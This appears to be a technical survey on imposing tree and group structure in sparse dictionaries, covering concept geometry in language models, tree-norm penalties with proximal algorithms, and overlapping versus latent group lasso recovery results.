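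*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) argues that language models encode such lattices. Xiong took concepts from five areas of WordNet, had GPT-4o label them with attributes such as "can fly", and fitted a direction and a threshold for each attribute. For animals in Gemma-7B, these recovered the labels with an F1 score of 83%, compared with 45% for random directions. Predicting which concept falls under which gave up to 77%, and less for abstract areas such as events. This is decent evidence that many attributes can be read off linearly. Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, so the lattice itself is not a finding. Some of the computed concepts are also doubtful. For example, the common subconcept of "horse" and "zebra" came out as pony, stallion, mare and foal, none of which are zebras.

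### Choosing the form by its probability

One could also let the data choose among several kinds of structure. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, did this for human categories. Their model considers trees, linear orders, rings, multidimensional spaces and other forms, each with a small grammar that generates graphs of that form. It scores a form F and a particular graph S by

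P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) P(S | F) P(F),

where D is the data. The first factor rewards fit, and the second favours graphs with fewer nodes. The best-scoring form was a tree for animal species and a chain, running from left to right, for the votes of Supreme Court judges.

The two trees of nationalities and professions fit the data equally well, so such a score would rank the one with 24 nodes higher only because of the prior. The prior would also rank nine separate atoms above either tree, but that ranking is better justified, because the trees' extra nodes are copies and the nine-atom model also predicts unseen combinations.

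The method can only choose among the forms it is given. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018) criticise the earlier model for this in *The emergence of organizing structure in conceptual representation*, and replace the list of forms with a different prior, a general preference for graphs with few links.

### The geometry of concepts in language models

If language models arranged concepts in a characteristic way, one could perhaps infer the right structure from the geometry of their representations. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes the main proposal. It studies the last layer, where a model compares its internal state with one vector per token (roughly, a word) to predict the next one.

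They define the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to the state, makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between, say, mammal words and bird words. Adding a vector changes the log odds between two words by its inner product with the difference of the two word vectors. So the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between any two animal word vectors, and therefore to "bird minus mammal". With the right choice of lengths, it is also perpendicular to "mammal minus animal", which makes the mammal vector the sum of the animal vector and a perpendicular refinement. Sibling concepts such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a *simplex*, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

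Applied to dictionaries, Park and colleagues' proposal is to look for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" instead of "animal" and "mammal", which are hard to separate because they share a large component. The extra information comes from the effect on the model's output and from the choice of inner product.

Perpendicularity does not help to choose between a tree and crossing attributes, because the same framework predicts that attributes one can vary independently, such as language and sex, are perpendicular too. If nationality is the parent category, the theory predicts that "French" is perpendicular to "French doctor minus French", which is the doctor direction. Treating nationality and profession as separate attributes gives the same prediction. A better test is whether "French doctor minus French" equals "Italian doctor minus Italian". If the same refinement appears under every parent,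 the attributes cross.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They first *whitened* the word vectors, applying a linear transformation that gives all directions equal variance across the vocabulary. They then estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. In Gemma, the remaining words had the predicted projections on average, and this pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words. Adding the "plant to animal" direction changed the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. The mammal-reptile changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual pairs did shift.

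### How much of the geometry is automatic

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that nearly any categories would look like this. The post reports similar plots for categories filled with random words and for random, untrained word vectors, and attributes them to the whitening. For example, whitening makes the vectors of six words in six dimensions exactly perpendicular. Suppose three of the words, a, b and c, are "bleggs", and a is the only "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, it is perpendicular to "lant minus blegg", although the categories mean nothing. (The post uses the sum, for which this relation fails, but the argument still holds with the average.) Gemma-2B has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions come close, with cosines of around 0.02.

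Park replied to an earlier version, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, with new baselines. Pairing each category with a random parent gives cosines far from zero. This offers limited reassurance, because nearly perpendicular vectors would also give cosines far from zero. For example, if child c and parent p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71.

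The shuffled vectors are more informative. In them, parent and refinement stay perpendicular as long as a child's words are a subset of its parent's, so this overlap alone can produce the effect. When Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of the words for each category, the effect disappeared in the shuffled vectors, with cosines around −0.2, but remained in the real ones. So something besides shared words must be involved, presumably a component that animal words have in common. The evidence for the simplices is weaker, because a few points in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always form a simplex.

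Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation for that common component. They prove that if words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, the main directions of variation in word2vec's vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. Word2vec is an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, but they found the same pattern in Gemma's word vectors as well. So the geometry may be real even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchies.

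The choice of inner product also matters in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a dictionary trained on word vectors without whitening had no coherent features. Park and colleagues' method for estimating the transformation works only for the last layer, but researchers train most sparse autoencoders on earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to inner layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", using linear maps from a child's representation to its parent's.

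### Signs of a forced tree

Duplicated atoms are the clearest sign that a tree has been imposed on crossing categories, but the exchange can make the copies look different. If each copy of "doctor" includes one unit of its own nationality's direction, and all the directions are perpendicular and of equal length, two copies have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Removing both parents' directions from both atoms before comparing them restores the similarity to 1. The copies fire on different people, so searching for atoms that fire together will not find them.

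Unstable parents are another sign of crossing categories. If nationality is the parent in some training runs and profession in others, with equal error, the order comes from the training, not the data. This is weaker evidence than duplication because a true tree can also be unstable. Rare features have noisy firing sets, and in Nava and Wyart's symmetric trees, the data determine the directions that split branches of the same height only up to a rotation.

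If the tree omits a child's second parent, an atom outside the child's path will fire on nearly all of the child's inputs. After absorption, that atom will instead fire on all related inputs except the child's. For crossing categories, one can also fit the smaller dictionary directly. If nine atoms without a tree reconstruct new people as well as 24 atoms with one, including people with combinations absent from training, then the tree's extra atoms are only copies.

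## Penalising features along a tree

Once the tree is chosen and each atom has a place in it, the mildest way to impose the tree is to change only the penalty and leave the model alone. Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, introduced such a penalty for regression so that some predictors would enter only after others. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, found a fast and exact way to compute with it and used it to learn whole dictionaries. The penalty is good at making supports follow the tree, but it also selects a direction for each child's atom, and which direction it selects depends on details that people usually set for other reasons.

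### The tree norm

Let T(j) be the group consisting of atom j and all its descendants, and let z_T(j) be the part of the code z that belongs to this group. The tree norm is

Ω(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ ‖z_T(j)‖,

with one term for each atom. The weights wⱼ are positive and usually equal to 1. The norm inside the sum is either L2, the square root of the sum of squares, or L∞, the largest absolute value. For a dictionary D, the code of an input x is the z that minimises

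½‖x − Dz‖² + λΩ(z),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Take a parent, atom 1, with two children, atoms 2 and 3. The groups are {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}, so with unit weights and L2 norms

Ω(z) = |z₂| + |z₃| + √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²).

If the groups did not overlap, this would be the *group lasso*, which switches whole groups of atoms on or off. It acts on groups as L1 acts on single coefficients. An unsquared norm has a kink at zero, so if a group has too little effect on the error, all its coefficients become exactly zero together. In the tree norm, every group is a complete subtree, so the atoms set to zero form a union of complete subtrees, and any atoms that remain form a connected piece of the tree that includes the root.

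The reason an active child makes its parent active is less obvious. Suppose z₂ is nonzero and z₁ is zero. The derivative of Ω with respect to z₁ is z₁ divided by the norm of the root group, so it is zero. The parent can therefore start to grow without increasing the penalty to first order, and it will do so unless its correlation with the remaining error is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues assign that exception probability zero. Under L1, by contrast, the parent stays at zero until its correlation with the error exceeds λ. In the L∞ version, growing the parent's coefficient does not increase the penalty at all until it becomes the largest in its group.

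Jenatton and colleagues point out that requiring nonnegative coefficients can set further coefficients to zero and break the tree rule, an exception that matters for sparse autoencoders. For example, suppose a parent and a child have perpendicular atoms of length one, λ is 1, and an input has correlation −1 with the parent's atom and 3 with the child's. The code is about (−0.55, 1.11) without the constraint but (0, 1) with it, so the child is active without its parent. This could easily happen when a child's atom contains too much of the parent's direction, because an exact reconstruction would then need a negative parent coefficient.

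The norm is a convex surrogate for the number of groups that contain at least one active atom. This number equals the size of the support after adding every missing ancestor, so leaving out a parent does not reduce it. In the comma example, a merged atom p + c placed below p gives a count of two for every comma even when p is off, the same as the separate atoms give. For coefficients between −1 and 1, the L∞ version with unit weights is the *convex envelope* of this count, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it.

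The same construction works for a forest, with one set of groups for each tree. *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2014) uses a forest so that some dimensions tend to enter each word's code before others.

### From the leaves to the root

Ordinary gradient methods handle the kinks badly and rarely produce exact zeros. *Proximal gradient* methods repeat two steps instead:

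1. Take a gradient step on the squared error alone, u = z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L, where L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.
2. Replace z with the vector v that minimises ½‖u − v‖² + (λ/L)Ω(v).

The map from u to v is the *proximal operator* of the penalty. A variant called FISTA converges faster by applying the same steps to a combination of earlier estimates.

The second step is easy for L1, where it moves every coefficient towards zero by a threshold and stops at zero. It is nearly as easy for a single group with an L2 norm, where it shortens the group's vector by the threshold without changing its direction, or sets the vector to zero if it is shorter than the threshold. The tree norm's groups overlap, but Jenatton and colleagues proved that it is enough to apply the single-group operation once to each group, as long as every group comes after the smaller groups inside it.

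Take the three groups above with a threshold of 1 and the input u = (3, 1.5, 0.5). The children's groups come first, which reduces 1.5 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0. The root group is now (3, 0.5, 0), with length 3.04. Shortening it by 1 multiplies everything by 0.671 and gives (2.01, 0.34, 0). Starting with the root gives something else:

| | Children first | Root first |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1.5, 0.5) | (3, 1.5, 0.5) |
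| After the first stage | (3, 0.5, 0) | (2.12, 1.06, 0.35) |
| After the second stage | (2.01, 0.34, 0) | (2.12, 0.06, 0) |
| ½‖u − v‖² + Ω(v) | 3.67 | 3.73 |

Both answers have the same support, but the second is not the minimum, and its coefficient for atom 2 is about a sixth of the correct one.

*On Decomposing the Proximal Map* (Yaoliang Yu, 2013) explains why the order matters. At the minimum, the difference u − v equals the sum of the groups' pulls at v. The pull of an L2 group has a fixed length and points along the group's coefficients, so it depends on their direction, not their size. (A group at zero can balance any pull up to the threshold.) When the root comes last, it multiplies all coefficients by the same factor, so the direction within each child's group stays the same and the pulls already subtracted for the children remain correct.

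If the root's step comes first, the later steps change the vector's direction, and the amount the root subtracted is no longer correct. In the example, the root's step subtracts along the direction (3, 1.5, 0.5), which takes 0.44 from the coefficient of atom 2. The children's steps then turn the vector almost entirely towards the parent's axis. At the final vector, the root should subtract only 0.03 from that coefficient, so the algorithm has subtracted too much.

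The L∞ version needs a different argument. Its single-group operation cuts the largest coefficients down to a common level. Coefficients that tie for the largest in a small group still tie after a bigger group's cut, so the small group's pull stays valid. Jenatton and colleagues also give a counterexample for every Lq norm with q above 1 other than L2 and L∞. Yu shows that in two or more dimensions, multiples of the L2 norm are the only penalties that scale in proportion to the vector and can be applied last after any other penalty of that kind.

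The shrinkage takes little computation. Each atom belongs to one group for every level from the root down to it, so one pass over p atoms in a tree of depth d takes on the order of pd operations. For the L2 norm, two sweeps reduce this to order p. The first goes up from the leaves and computes each group's shrinkage factor, using the squared lengths already computed for its children. The second goes down and multiplies the factors along each path. In the example, the factors are 0.671 for the root group, 1/3 for atom 2 and 0 for atom 3, and atom 2 ends at 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.671 = 0.34.

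Statisticians still use the method. *Subspace decompositions for association structure learning in multivariate categorical response regression* (2024) solves its overlapping group penalty with a blockwise algorithm of this type.

With the L1 penalty and nonnegative coefficients, one proximal step of the procedure from z = 0 gives ReLU(Dᵀx − λ)/L. This is a sparse autoencoder's encoder with the atoms as weights and −λ as bias. With the tree norm, the pass from leaves to root comes after the ReLU. *Learning Efficient Structured Sparse Models* (2012) builds an encoder from several such layers, each performing one iteration of a hierarchical solver, and trains the weights. Later designs such as *Tree SAE* put the tree into the autoencoder's architecture instead.

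### Learning the atoms as well

To learn a dictionary, Jenatton and colleagues alternate between codes and atoms. With the dictionary fixed, they solve the convex coding problem for every training signal, starting from the previous codes. With the codes fixed, they go through the atoms one at a time. The update for atom j adds the leftover errors of all signals, weighted by how much each signal uses the atom:

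dⱼ ← dⱼ + Σᵢ zᵢⱼ(xᵢ − Dzᵢ) / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²,

and then projects the result back onto the set of allowed atoms. For image patches, this set contains all vectors of length at most one. For documents, it contains the probability distributions over words. About five rounds through the atoms are enough before returning to the codes.

Each half of the alternation is convex, but the whole problem is not, so the method may not find the best solution. Jenatton and colleagues report that their results were stable in practice and that they saw no sign of bad local minima.

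They also argue that a tree prior suits dictionary learning better than regression. In regression the predictors already have meanings, so somebody has to know how to arrange them. Learned atoms initially have no meaning, so they "self-organize" to match whatever tree the penalty contains. A learned dictionary that fits its tree is therefore poor evidence that the data had that tree. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) later make a similar remark about arbitrary structures in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, where they obtain an orderly map of atoms by replacing the tree with a two-dimensional grid.

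### Wavelets, image patches and documents

Wavelets provide the cleanest test because the dictionary is fixed and the tree is known. A *wavelet* basis describes an image by patterns at several scales, and each coarse pattern has four finer ones below it in the tree that cover the same area. An edge tends to produce large coefficients along a whole branch, while smooth regions produce coefficients near zero across whole branches.

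Jenatton and colleagues added noise to 12 standard images and tried to remove it with five penalties, each at its best λ. With Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, and noise with a standard deviation of 25 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the average results in decibels were as follows, where higher is better:

| Penalty | Without tree | With tree |
|---|---|---|
| Count of coefficients or groups | 24.44 | 25.27 |
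| L1, or tree norm with L2 | 25.30 | 26.41 |
| Tree norm with L∞ | – | 26.14 |

The tree improves denoising by 0.8 to 1.1 decibels with both convex and nonconvex penalties, so the gain does not depend on convexity. One decibel corresponds to a cut of about 20% in squared error. The gain over L1 was about 0.4 decibels at a noise level of 5 and 1.5 at a level of 100. None of these results came near the best denoising methods of the time. Because the basis is orthonormal, a single proximal step solves the whole problem, which takes 0.013 seconds for a 512 by 512 pixel image. The methods without a tree were seven to eight times faster.

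Zhao and colleagues had earlier found the same advantage on simulated signals of 16 time points with heavy noise. When the true coefficients filled a complete tree, the average model error was 112.6 with L1 and 76.9 with the L2 tree norm. They also ran a simulation with 10 main effects and 45 interactions between them, in which each interaction had two parents and could enter only after both. When the true model had no interactions, the L∞ version of the penalty reduced the error from 3.4 with L1 to 1.5. When the interactions were much stronger than most of the main effects, the L∞ version raised the error from 11.5 to 26.1, while the L2 version, at 12.0, did about as well as L1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty's built-in assumption that children have smaller effects than their parents.

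The main experiment with learned dictionaries used 100,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from natural photographs. Jenatton and colleagues trained dictionaries on half of them, removed pixels from other patches, and used the remaining pixels to find a code and fill in the gaps. They compared 21 balanced trees of depth 3 or 4, with at most 401 atoms, against flat dictionaries of the same sizes. The tree norm used L∞ with unit weights, and they chose the tree and the penalty strengths on a separate validation set.

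| Missing pixels | Error, flat | Error, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 |

The errors are mean squared errors times 100, with a spread of at most 0.3 over four runs. The tree reduced the error by 4% with 50% of the pixels missing and by 9% with 90% missing. At that level, it helped at all 13 dictionary sizes tested with trees of depth 3. So the tree rule is most useful when an input contains too little information to select atoms reliably without it, as one would expect of a prior.

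It is harder to tell whether photographs have a tree structure. In regression, one could shuffle the predictors among the nodes and see whether the advantage disappears. This control is impossible with learned atoms, because they would adapt to their new positions. The experiment compares using a tree with using no structure, and when 90% of the pixels are missing, many other restrictions on the supports might also have helped.

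The experiments on text produced readable hierarchies but did not improve accuracy. When the codes are nonnegative and each atom is a distribution over words, the atoms act as topics, and the tree norm gives an optimisation-based counterpart to probabilistic topic hierarchies. A tree of 13 topics learned from 1,714 machine-learning conference papers had common function words at the root and subjects such as neuroscience and optimisation below it. Jenatton and colleagues chose λ by hand for this example.

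They then used topics as inputs to a classifier that sorted 1,425 postings into two newsgroups, one on atheism and one on religion. Over ten random splits, the flat and tree dictionaries performed about equally well, and both did better than principal component analysis, nonnegative matrix factorization and a standard topic model. A classifier that used all 13,312 word counts directly did better than any of these, with 90.9% correct, so any benefit of the tree here comes from people being able to read it.

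### Which direction the penalty gives a child

With wavelets, the atoms are known and the penalty affects only the codes. When the atoms are learned too, the parent–child exchange becomes possible. Unlike a count of active atoms, the tree norm depends on coefficient sizes, so it selects a value of t. In a small example, we can calculate whether this value is the right one.

Let a_p and a_c be the true directions of a parent and its child, perpendicular and of length one. Inputs with both features have the form s a_p + a_c, where s is the parent's strength and the child's strength is 1. Assume that inputs with the parent alone have already fixed the parent's atom at a_p. The child's atom may point along a_c + m a_p for any m, so m = 0 is the true direction, and m corresponds to −t in the exchange. Since atoms have length one, the exact code is

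parent: s − m, child: √(1 + m²).

Write C for the child's coefficient √(1 + m²). With unit weights, the penalties for such an input are

- L1: |s − m| + C
- L2 tree norm: √((s − m)² + C²) + C
- L∞ tree norm: max(|s − m|, C) + C

Minimising each of them over m gives the direction that training favours:

| Penalty | Best m for s = 1 | Cost there, and at m = 0 | Best m for s = 2 | Cost there, and at m = 0 |
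|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1.41, 2 | 2 | 2.24, 3 |
| L2 tree norm | 0.31 | 2.30, 2.41 | 0.55 | 2.99, 3.24 |
| L∞ tree norm | 0 | 2, 2 | 0.75 | 2.50, 3 |

L1 leads to full absorption at either strength, as in the comma example. The L2 tree norm reduces absorption because the child's coefficient appears in both terms, so increasing it raises the penalty more, while decreasing the parent's coefficient lowers the penalty less. But at m = 0 the decrease in penalty is still larger than the increase, and the best atom keeps about a third of the parent's direction.

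The L∞ norm finds the true direction when both strengths are 1 only because the parent's coefficient never exceeds the child's in that case, so shrinking it doesn't lower the penalty. With s = 2, the parent's coefficient starts out larger, and tilting the child's atom towards the parent's lowers the penalty until both coefficients equal 1.25, at m = 0.75. The two atoms then have a cosine similarity of 0.6, although the true directions are perpendicular. If half the inputs have s = 1 and half have s = 2, the average penalty is lowest at m = 0.35.

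The weights also affect the best m. Tripling the weight of the child's own group reduces it from 0.31 to 0.17 for the L2 norm with s = 1. Doubling that weight reduces it from 0.75 to 0.58 for the L∞ norm with s = 2. No finite weight makes the best m exactly zero for the L2 norm, because a small tilt always lowers the parent's contribution to the penalty and barely raises the child's.

Making λ very small does not avoid the problem. Every m reconstructs the inputs perfectly, so even the weakest penalty determines which m is optimal, and it leads to the same choice. A larger λ also causes shrinkage.

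The tree norm does at least make the support satisfy the tree rule. Suppose training starts from the fully merged atom, m = 1, with s = 1 and λ = 0.1. Under L1 the parent stays inactive whenever the child is present, whereas under the L2 tree norm it becomes active, with a coefficient of about 0.24 where the true value is 1. The child's atom still carries most of the parent's contribution, and checking only which atoms are active would not reveal this.

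These calculations matter for interpreting learned hierarchies. Mairal and colleagues observe that in their dictionaries of image patches, "children often look like their parent, but sharper and with small variations". They used the L∞ norm with unit weights, the penalty under which truly perpendicular features are learned with a cosine of 0.6 between them if the parent is twice as strong as the child. Coarse and fine patterns in photographs may well resemble each other, but the penalty would produce some resemblance whenever parents are stronger than their children, and we can't distinguish the two causes from the pictures alone.

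In *Tree-aggregated compositional regression under measurement error* (2026), the data identify the leaf coefficients, but different sets of node values can represent the same coefficients. The penalty depends on the "least costly tree representation", which its weights determine. Once the parameter that controls these weights reaches 1, the penalty is the plain L1 norm and the tree has no effect.

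A partial remedy is to undo the tilt after training by subtracting each child atom's component along the parent's atom and adding the corresponding amount to the parent's coefficients. When m is positive, as for every tilt in the table, the parent's coefficients only grow, so the codes stay nonnegative and the reconstructions do not change. In the example, this recovers a_c for any norm, weights or strengths because the true directions are perpendicular. If the network's own direction for "comma" leaned towards "punctuation mark", the same correction would remove a real part of it.

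## Group penalties with overlapping groups, and when they select the right features

The tree norm works because its groups are nested. An atom with two parents needs groups that overlap without nesting, and the two ways to penalise such groups have opposite effects. Statisticians have worked out when group penalties select the right atoms, but their theorems assume that the atoms are already known.

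Both penalties extend the group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006 for regression. It has the same form as the L2 tree norm,

Ω(z) = Σ_g w_g ‖z_g‖,

where z_g is the part of the code in group g, but its groups do not overlap. With groups of one atom and equal weights, this is the *lasso*, the statisticians' name for regression with an L1 penalty. Yuan and Lin set w_g to the square root of the group's size, so that large groups do not get an advantage over small ones.

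### Removing groups or keeping them

Take three atoms and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The same formula with unit weights gives

√(z₁² + z₂²) + √(z₂² + z₃²).

Like the tree norm, this *overlapping group lasso* tends to set the coefficients of whole groups of atoms to zero. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) prove in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms* that if the noise is continuous and the solution is sparse enough, the atoms with zero coefficients form a union of groups with probability one. Setting group {1, 2} to zero leaves only atom 3, and setting {2, 3} to zero leaves only atom 1. Atom 2 is in both groups, so it can remain only if neither group is set to zero.

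The *latent group lasso* in *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (Obozinski, Jacob and Vert, 2011) splits the code z into v + v′, where v uses only atoms 1 and 2 and v′ uses only atoms 2 and 3. Its penalty is the smallest possible value of ‖v‖ + ‖v′‖ over all such splits. If v is zero, v′ can still use atom 2, so the atoms with nonzero coefficients form a union of groups. For these two groups, the penalty equals √(z₂² + (|z₁| + |z₃|)²). The penalty for the code (1, 1, 1) is 2.24, compared with 2.83 under the first penalty. In practice, one can give each group its own copy of atom 2 and run the ordinary group lasso.

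| Penalty on {1, 2} and {2, 3} | Possible supports | Role of atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | none, {1}, {3}, {1, 2, 3} | child of 1 and 3 |
| Latent | none, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | parent of 1 and 3 |

So the same two groups describe opposite hierarchies, depending on the penalty. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) points out that the two penalties have "significantly different purposes", but papers use "overlapping groups" for both, so readers have to check the formula to see which one is meant.

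### A child with two parents

"Paris" needs both of its parents, "city" and "French", while "racket" needs only one of "tennis" and "squash". The two rules require different groups:

| Rule | Overlapping penalty | Latent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents needed | {Paris}, {city, Paris}, {French, Paris} | {city}, {French}, {city, French, Paris} |
| One parent suffices | impossible | {tennis}, {squash}, {tennis, racket}, {squash, racket} |

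The first row follows a general method from *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (Yan and Bien, 2015). For any directed acyclic graph, one can apply either the overlapping penalty to groups made of each atom and its descendants, or the latent penalty to groups made of each atom and its ancestors. Both require all the ancestors of an active atom to be active.

If "city" and "French" each have weight 1 as groups of their own in the latent penalty, the group of three needs a weight above √2. Otherwise, using the group of three for the two parents can give a lower penalty than using their own groups, and "Paris" will switch on whenever both are active. The square root of the group's size, √3, is large enough.

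The overlapping penalty cannot express the rule for "racket". Since its set of zeros is always a union of groups, the intersection of any two possible supports is also a possible support. If {tennis, racket} and {squash, racket} are both possible, then so is {racket} alone, which the rule forbids. Using the groups from the first row would make "tennis" active at every squash match.

However, the supports that cause this problem also make the atom easier to identify. The two supports of "racket" share no other atom, so the intersection argument from the classical uniqueness theorems can determine its direction. The argument cannot do this for a child under the overlapping penalty if the child may not appear alone. The intersection of all the supports that contain the child is itself a possible support, so it must contain another atom. That atom appears wherever the child does, which is the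 condition required for the parent–child exchange.

### How much each penalty shrinks a child

The overlapping and latent penalties give different coefficients even when both can enforce the same hierarchy. Yan and Bien found that researchers had been using one or the other without discussing the choice. The overlapping penalty places a deep atom in the group of every ancestor, and each of these groups shrinks its coefficient again. The latent penalty shrinks coefficients about equally at all depths.

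For example, take a chain of four perpendicular atoms, each the parent of the next, and let the input have strength 1 along all of them. With λ = 0.2, unit weights for the overlapping penalty and square-root weights for the latent one, the coefficients are:

| | Root | Second | Third | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Latent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

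From the first row alone, a reader might conclude that specific features are weaker than general ones. Yan and Bien prove that on a chain this distortion grows at least exponentially with the distance between two atoms. Giving deep atoms smaller weights inside each group can reduce it, but the proximal operator then takes longer to compute. Yan and Bien add that the stronger shrinkage of deep atoms can be an advantage if the true model is very sparse.

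The exact pass from the leaves to the root does not work for the latent penalty. Yan and Bien found an exact method only for chains, so they divide other graphs into chains and cycle through them until the solution converges. When a feature has two parents, the overlapping penalty also needs repeated passes, because groups such as {city, Paris} and {French, Paris} overlap without being nested.

In the earlier example, the latent penalty leads to more absorption than the L2 tree norm, even though it shrinks the coefficients less. The parent and child directions there were perpendicular, with strengths s and 1, and the child's learned atom was a_c + m a_p, where m = 0 was correct. With weights 1 and √2, the latent penalty is √2 times the L2 norm of the code if the child's coefficient is at least as large as the parent's, and the L1 norm otherwise. The best m is s/2, which is 0.5 for s = 1 and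 1 for s = 2, compared with 0.31 and 0.55 under the L2 tree norm. The latent penalty penalizes a large child coefficient less, so it does less to stop the child's atom from taking over the parent's direction.

### When the penalty selects the right groups

The recovery theorems come from regression, where each of n observations gives one equation for the unknown coefficients. In sparse coding, the signal's coordinates correspond to the observations and the atoms correspond to the predictors. A larger n therefore means more coordinates per activation vector, and the network's width fixes that number. More training inputs may improve the dictionary, but they do not add equations for any single code.

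For groups that do not overlap, Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, extends the lasso's "irrepresentable condition". The penalty pulls the active coefficients towards zero, which leaves part of the signal unexplained. An inactive group stays off only if its atoms do not match this remainder too well. In symbols, the condition is

‖C_iJ C_JJ⁻¹ u‖ / w_i < 1 for every inactive group i.

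Here C contains the inner products between atoms (covariances in regression), J is the set of active atoms, and u contains the terms w_j z_j/‖z_j‖ for the active groups. If the condition holds and λ shrinks at a suitable rate, the probability of selecting exactly the right groups tends to one as n grows. If the left-hand side exceeds 1 for some inactive group, no choice of λ recovers both the groups and the coefficients. If it equals 1, either outcome is possible when a group has more than one atom.

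Suppose a parent and a child are active with equal strength, their atoms are perpendicular, and a third, inactive atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each. Under the lasso, the left-hand side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so recovery fails. If the parent and child form one group and all weights are 1, this value falls to 0.85 and recovery succeeds. But if the pair has the customary weight of √2, the value is 1.2 again, so the benefit here comes entirely from penalizing the pair less.

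Bach points out that lowering the weights of the active groups and raising the others can always make the condition hold. This requires knowing which groups are active, so he proposes an adaptive scheme that estimates the weights from the data. He calls his result "rather disappointing" for group selection in practice, because discarding the small groups in an ordinary least-squares fit would work without the condition. Both approaches assume an invertible covariance matrix, which rules out dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

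With the overlapping penalty, the pull on an atom is the sum of the pulls from all active groups that contain it, and the condition has the same form. It guarantees recovery of the *hull*, the smallest support allowed by the penalty that contains the true one. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach give an example with the groups {1} and {1, 2} in which only atom 1 is truly active. In a hierarchy, atom 2 is the parent of atom 1, and the penalty will select both. So if the tree is wrong, or a child occurs without its parent, the estimated supports will still obey the tree. The parent's coefficient may tend to zero, but it will not be exactly zero.

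They also prove a version that allows more atoms than dimensions, in which the probability of selecting the wrong hull falls exponentially with n. The rate depends on the groups, the smallest true coefficient and how much of the hull the true support fills. In simulations with 400 predictors in a row, where only a contiguous stretch of 24 mattered, the penalty with equal weights tended to select every predictor. They also tried halving a predictor's weight in a group once for each smaller group inside it that also contained the predictor. With these weights, the penalty did better than the lasso, provided the true pattern was close to contiguous.

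For the latent penalty, Obozinski and colleagues prove a similar result about which groups are active. Its condition is harder to satisfy because an inactive group can share atoms with an active one, and so match the remainder even if all the atoms are perpendicular. If a tree has square-root weights and an input uses every atom on a path of L atoms with equal strength, the left-hand side for an inactive sibling of the last atom is √((L − 1)/L). This is 0.71 for a path of two atoms and 0.89 for a path of five, so it takes less noise to activate the wrong sibling deeper in the tree. For some collections of groups, such as {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, no fixed weights can recover every union.

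### How many measurements grouping saves

Accurate coefficients often matter more than an exactly correct support. The usual requirement is then a *restricted eigenvalue* condition, which means that no sparse combination of atoms nearly cancels out. The quantitative spark condition of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg is similar. Grouping weakens the requirement, because it only has to hold for combinations of whole groups.

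Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, use a version of this condition for groups that do not overlap. Among codes whose active groups contain at most s atoms in total, let ρ₊(s) and ρ₋(s) be the largest and smallest values of ‖Dz‖²/‖z‖², up to a fixed scaling. The condition is

(ρ₊(s) − ρ₋(2s)) / ρ₋(s) ≤ c

for a sufficiently small constant c. With random measurements, the number needed is then of order

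- q ln(p/q) for the lasso, where q of the p coefficients are nonzero;
- k + g ln(m/g) for the group lasso, where g of the m groups are active and contain k atoms in total.

The logarithms come from having to find out which atoms or groups are active. With the group lasso, the logarithm is counted once per group, but the method also has to estimate all k coefficients in the active groups, including any that are really zero.

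In their simulation with correct groups, 64 of 512 coefficients were nonzero, and they filled 16 of the 128 groups of four. Ignoring constants, the formulas give about 133 measurements for the lasso and 97 for the group lasso. In one run with 192 measurements, the relative error was 0.34 for the lasso and 0.04 for the group lasso. In another run, the 64 nonzero coefficients were scattered over 16 groups of 16. The lasso's error was similar, at 0.36, but the group lasso's rose to 0.67. The active groups in this run contained 256 coefficients, more than the number of measurements.

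Unequal group sizes can also hurt the group lasso. It did worse than the lasso when each active group contained a single atom and half of the other groups were large. Huang and Zhang argue that the penalty inherently favours large groups and that tuning the weights is not a practical remedy.

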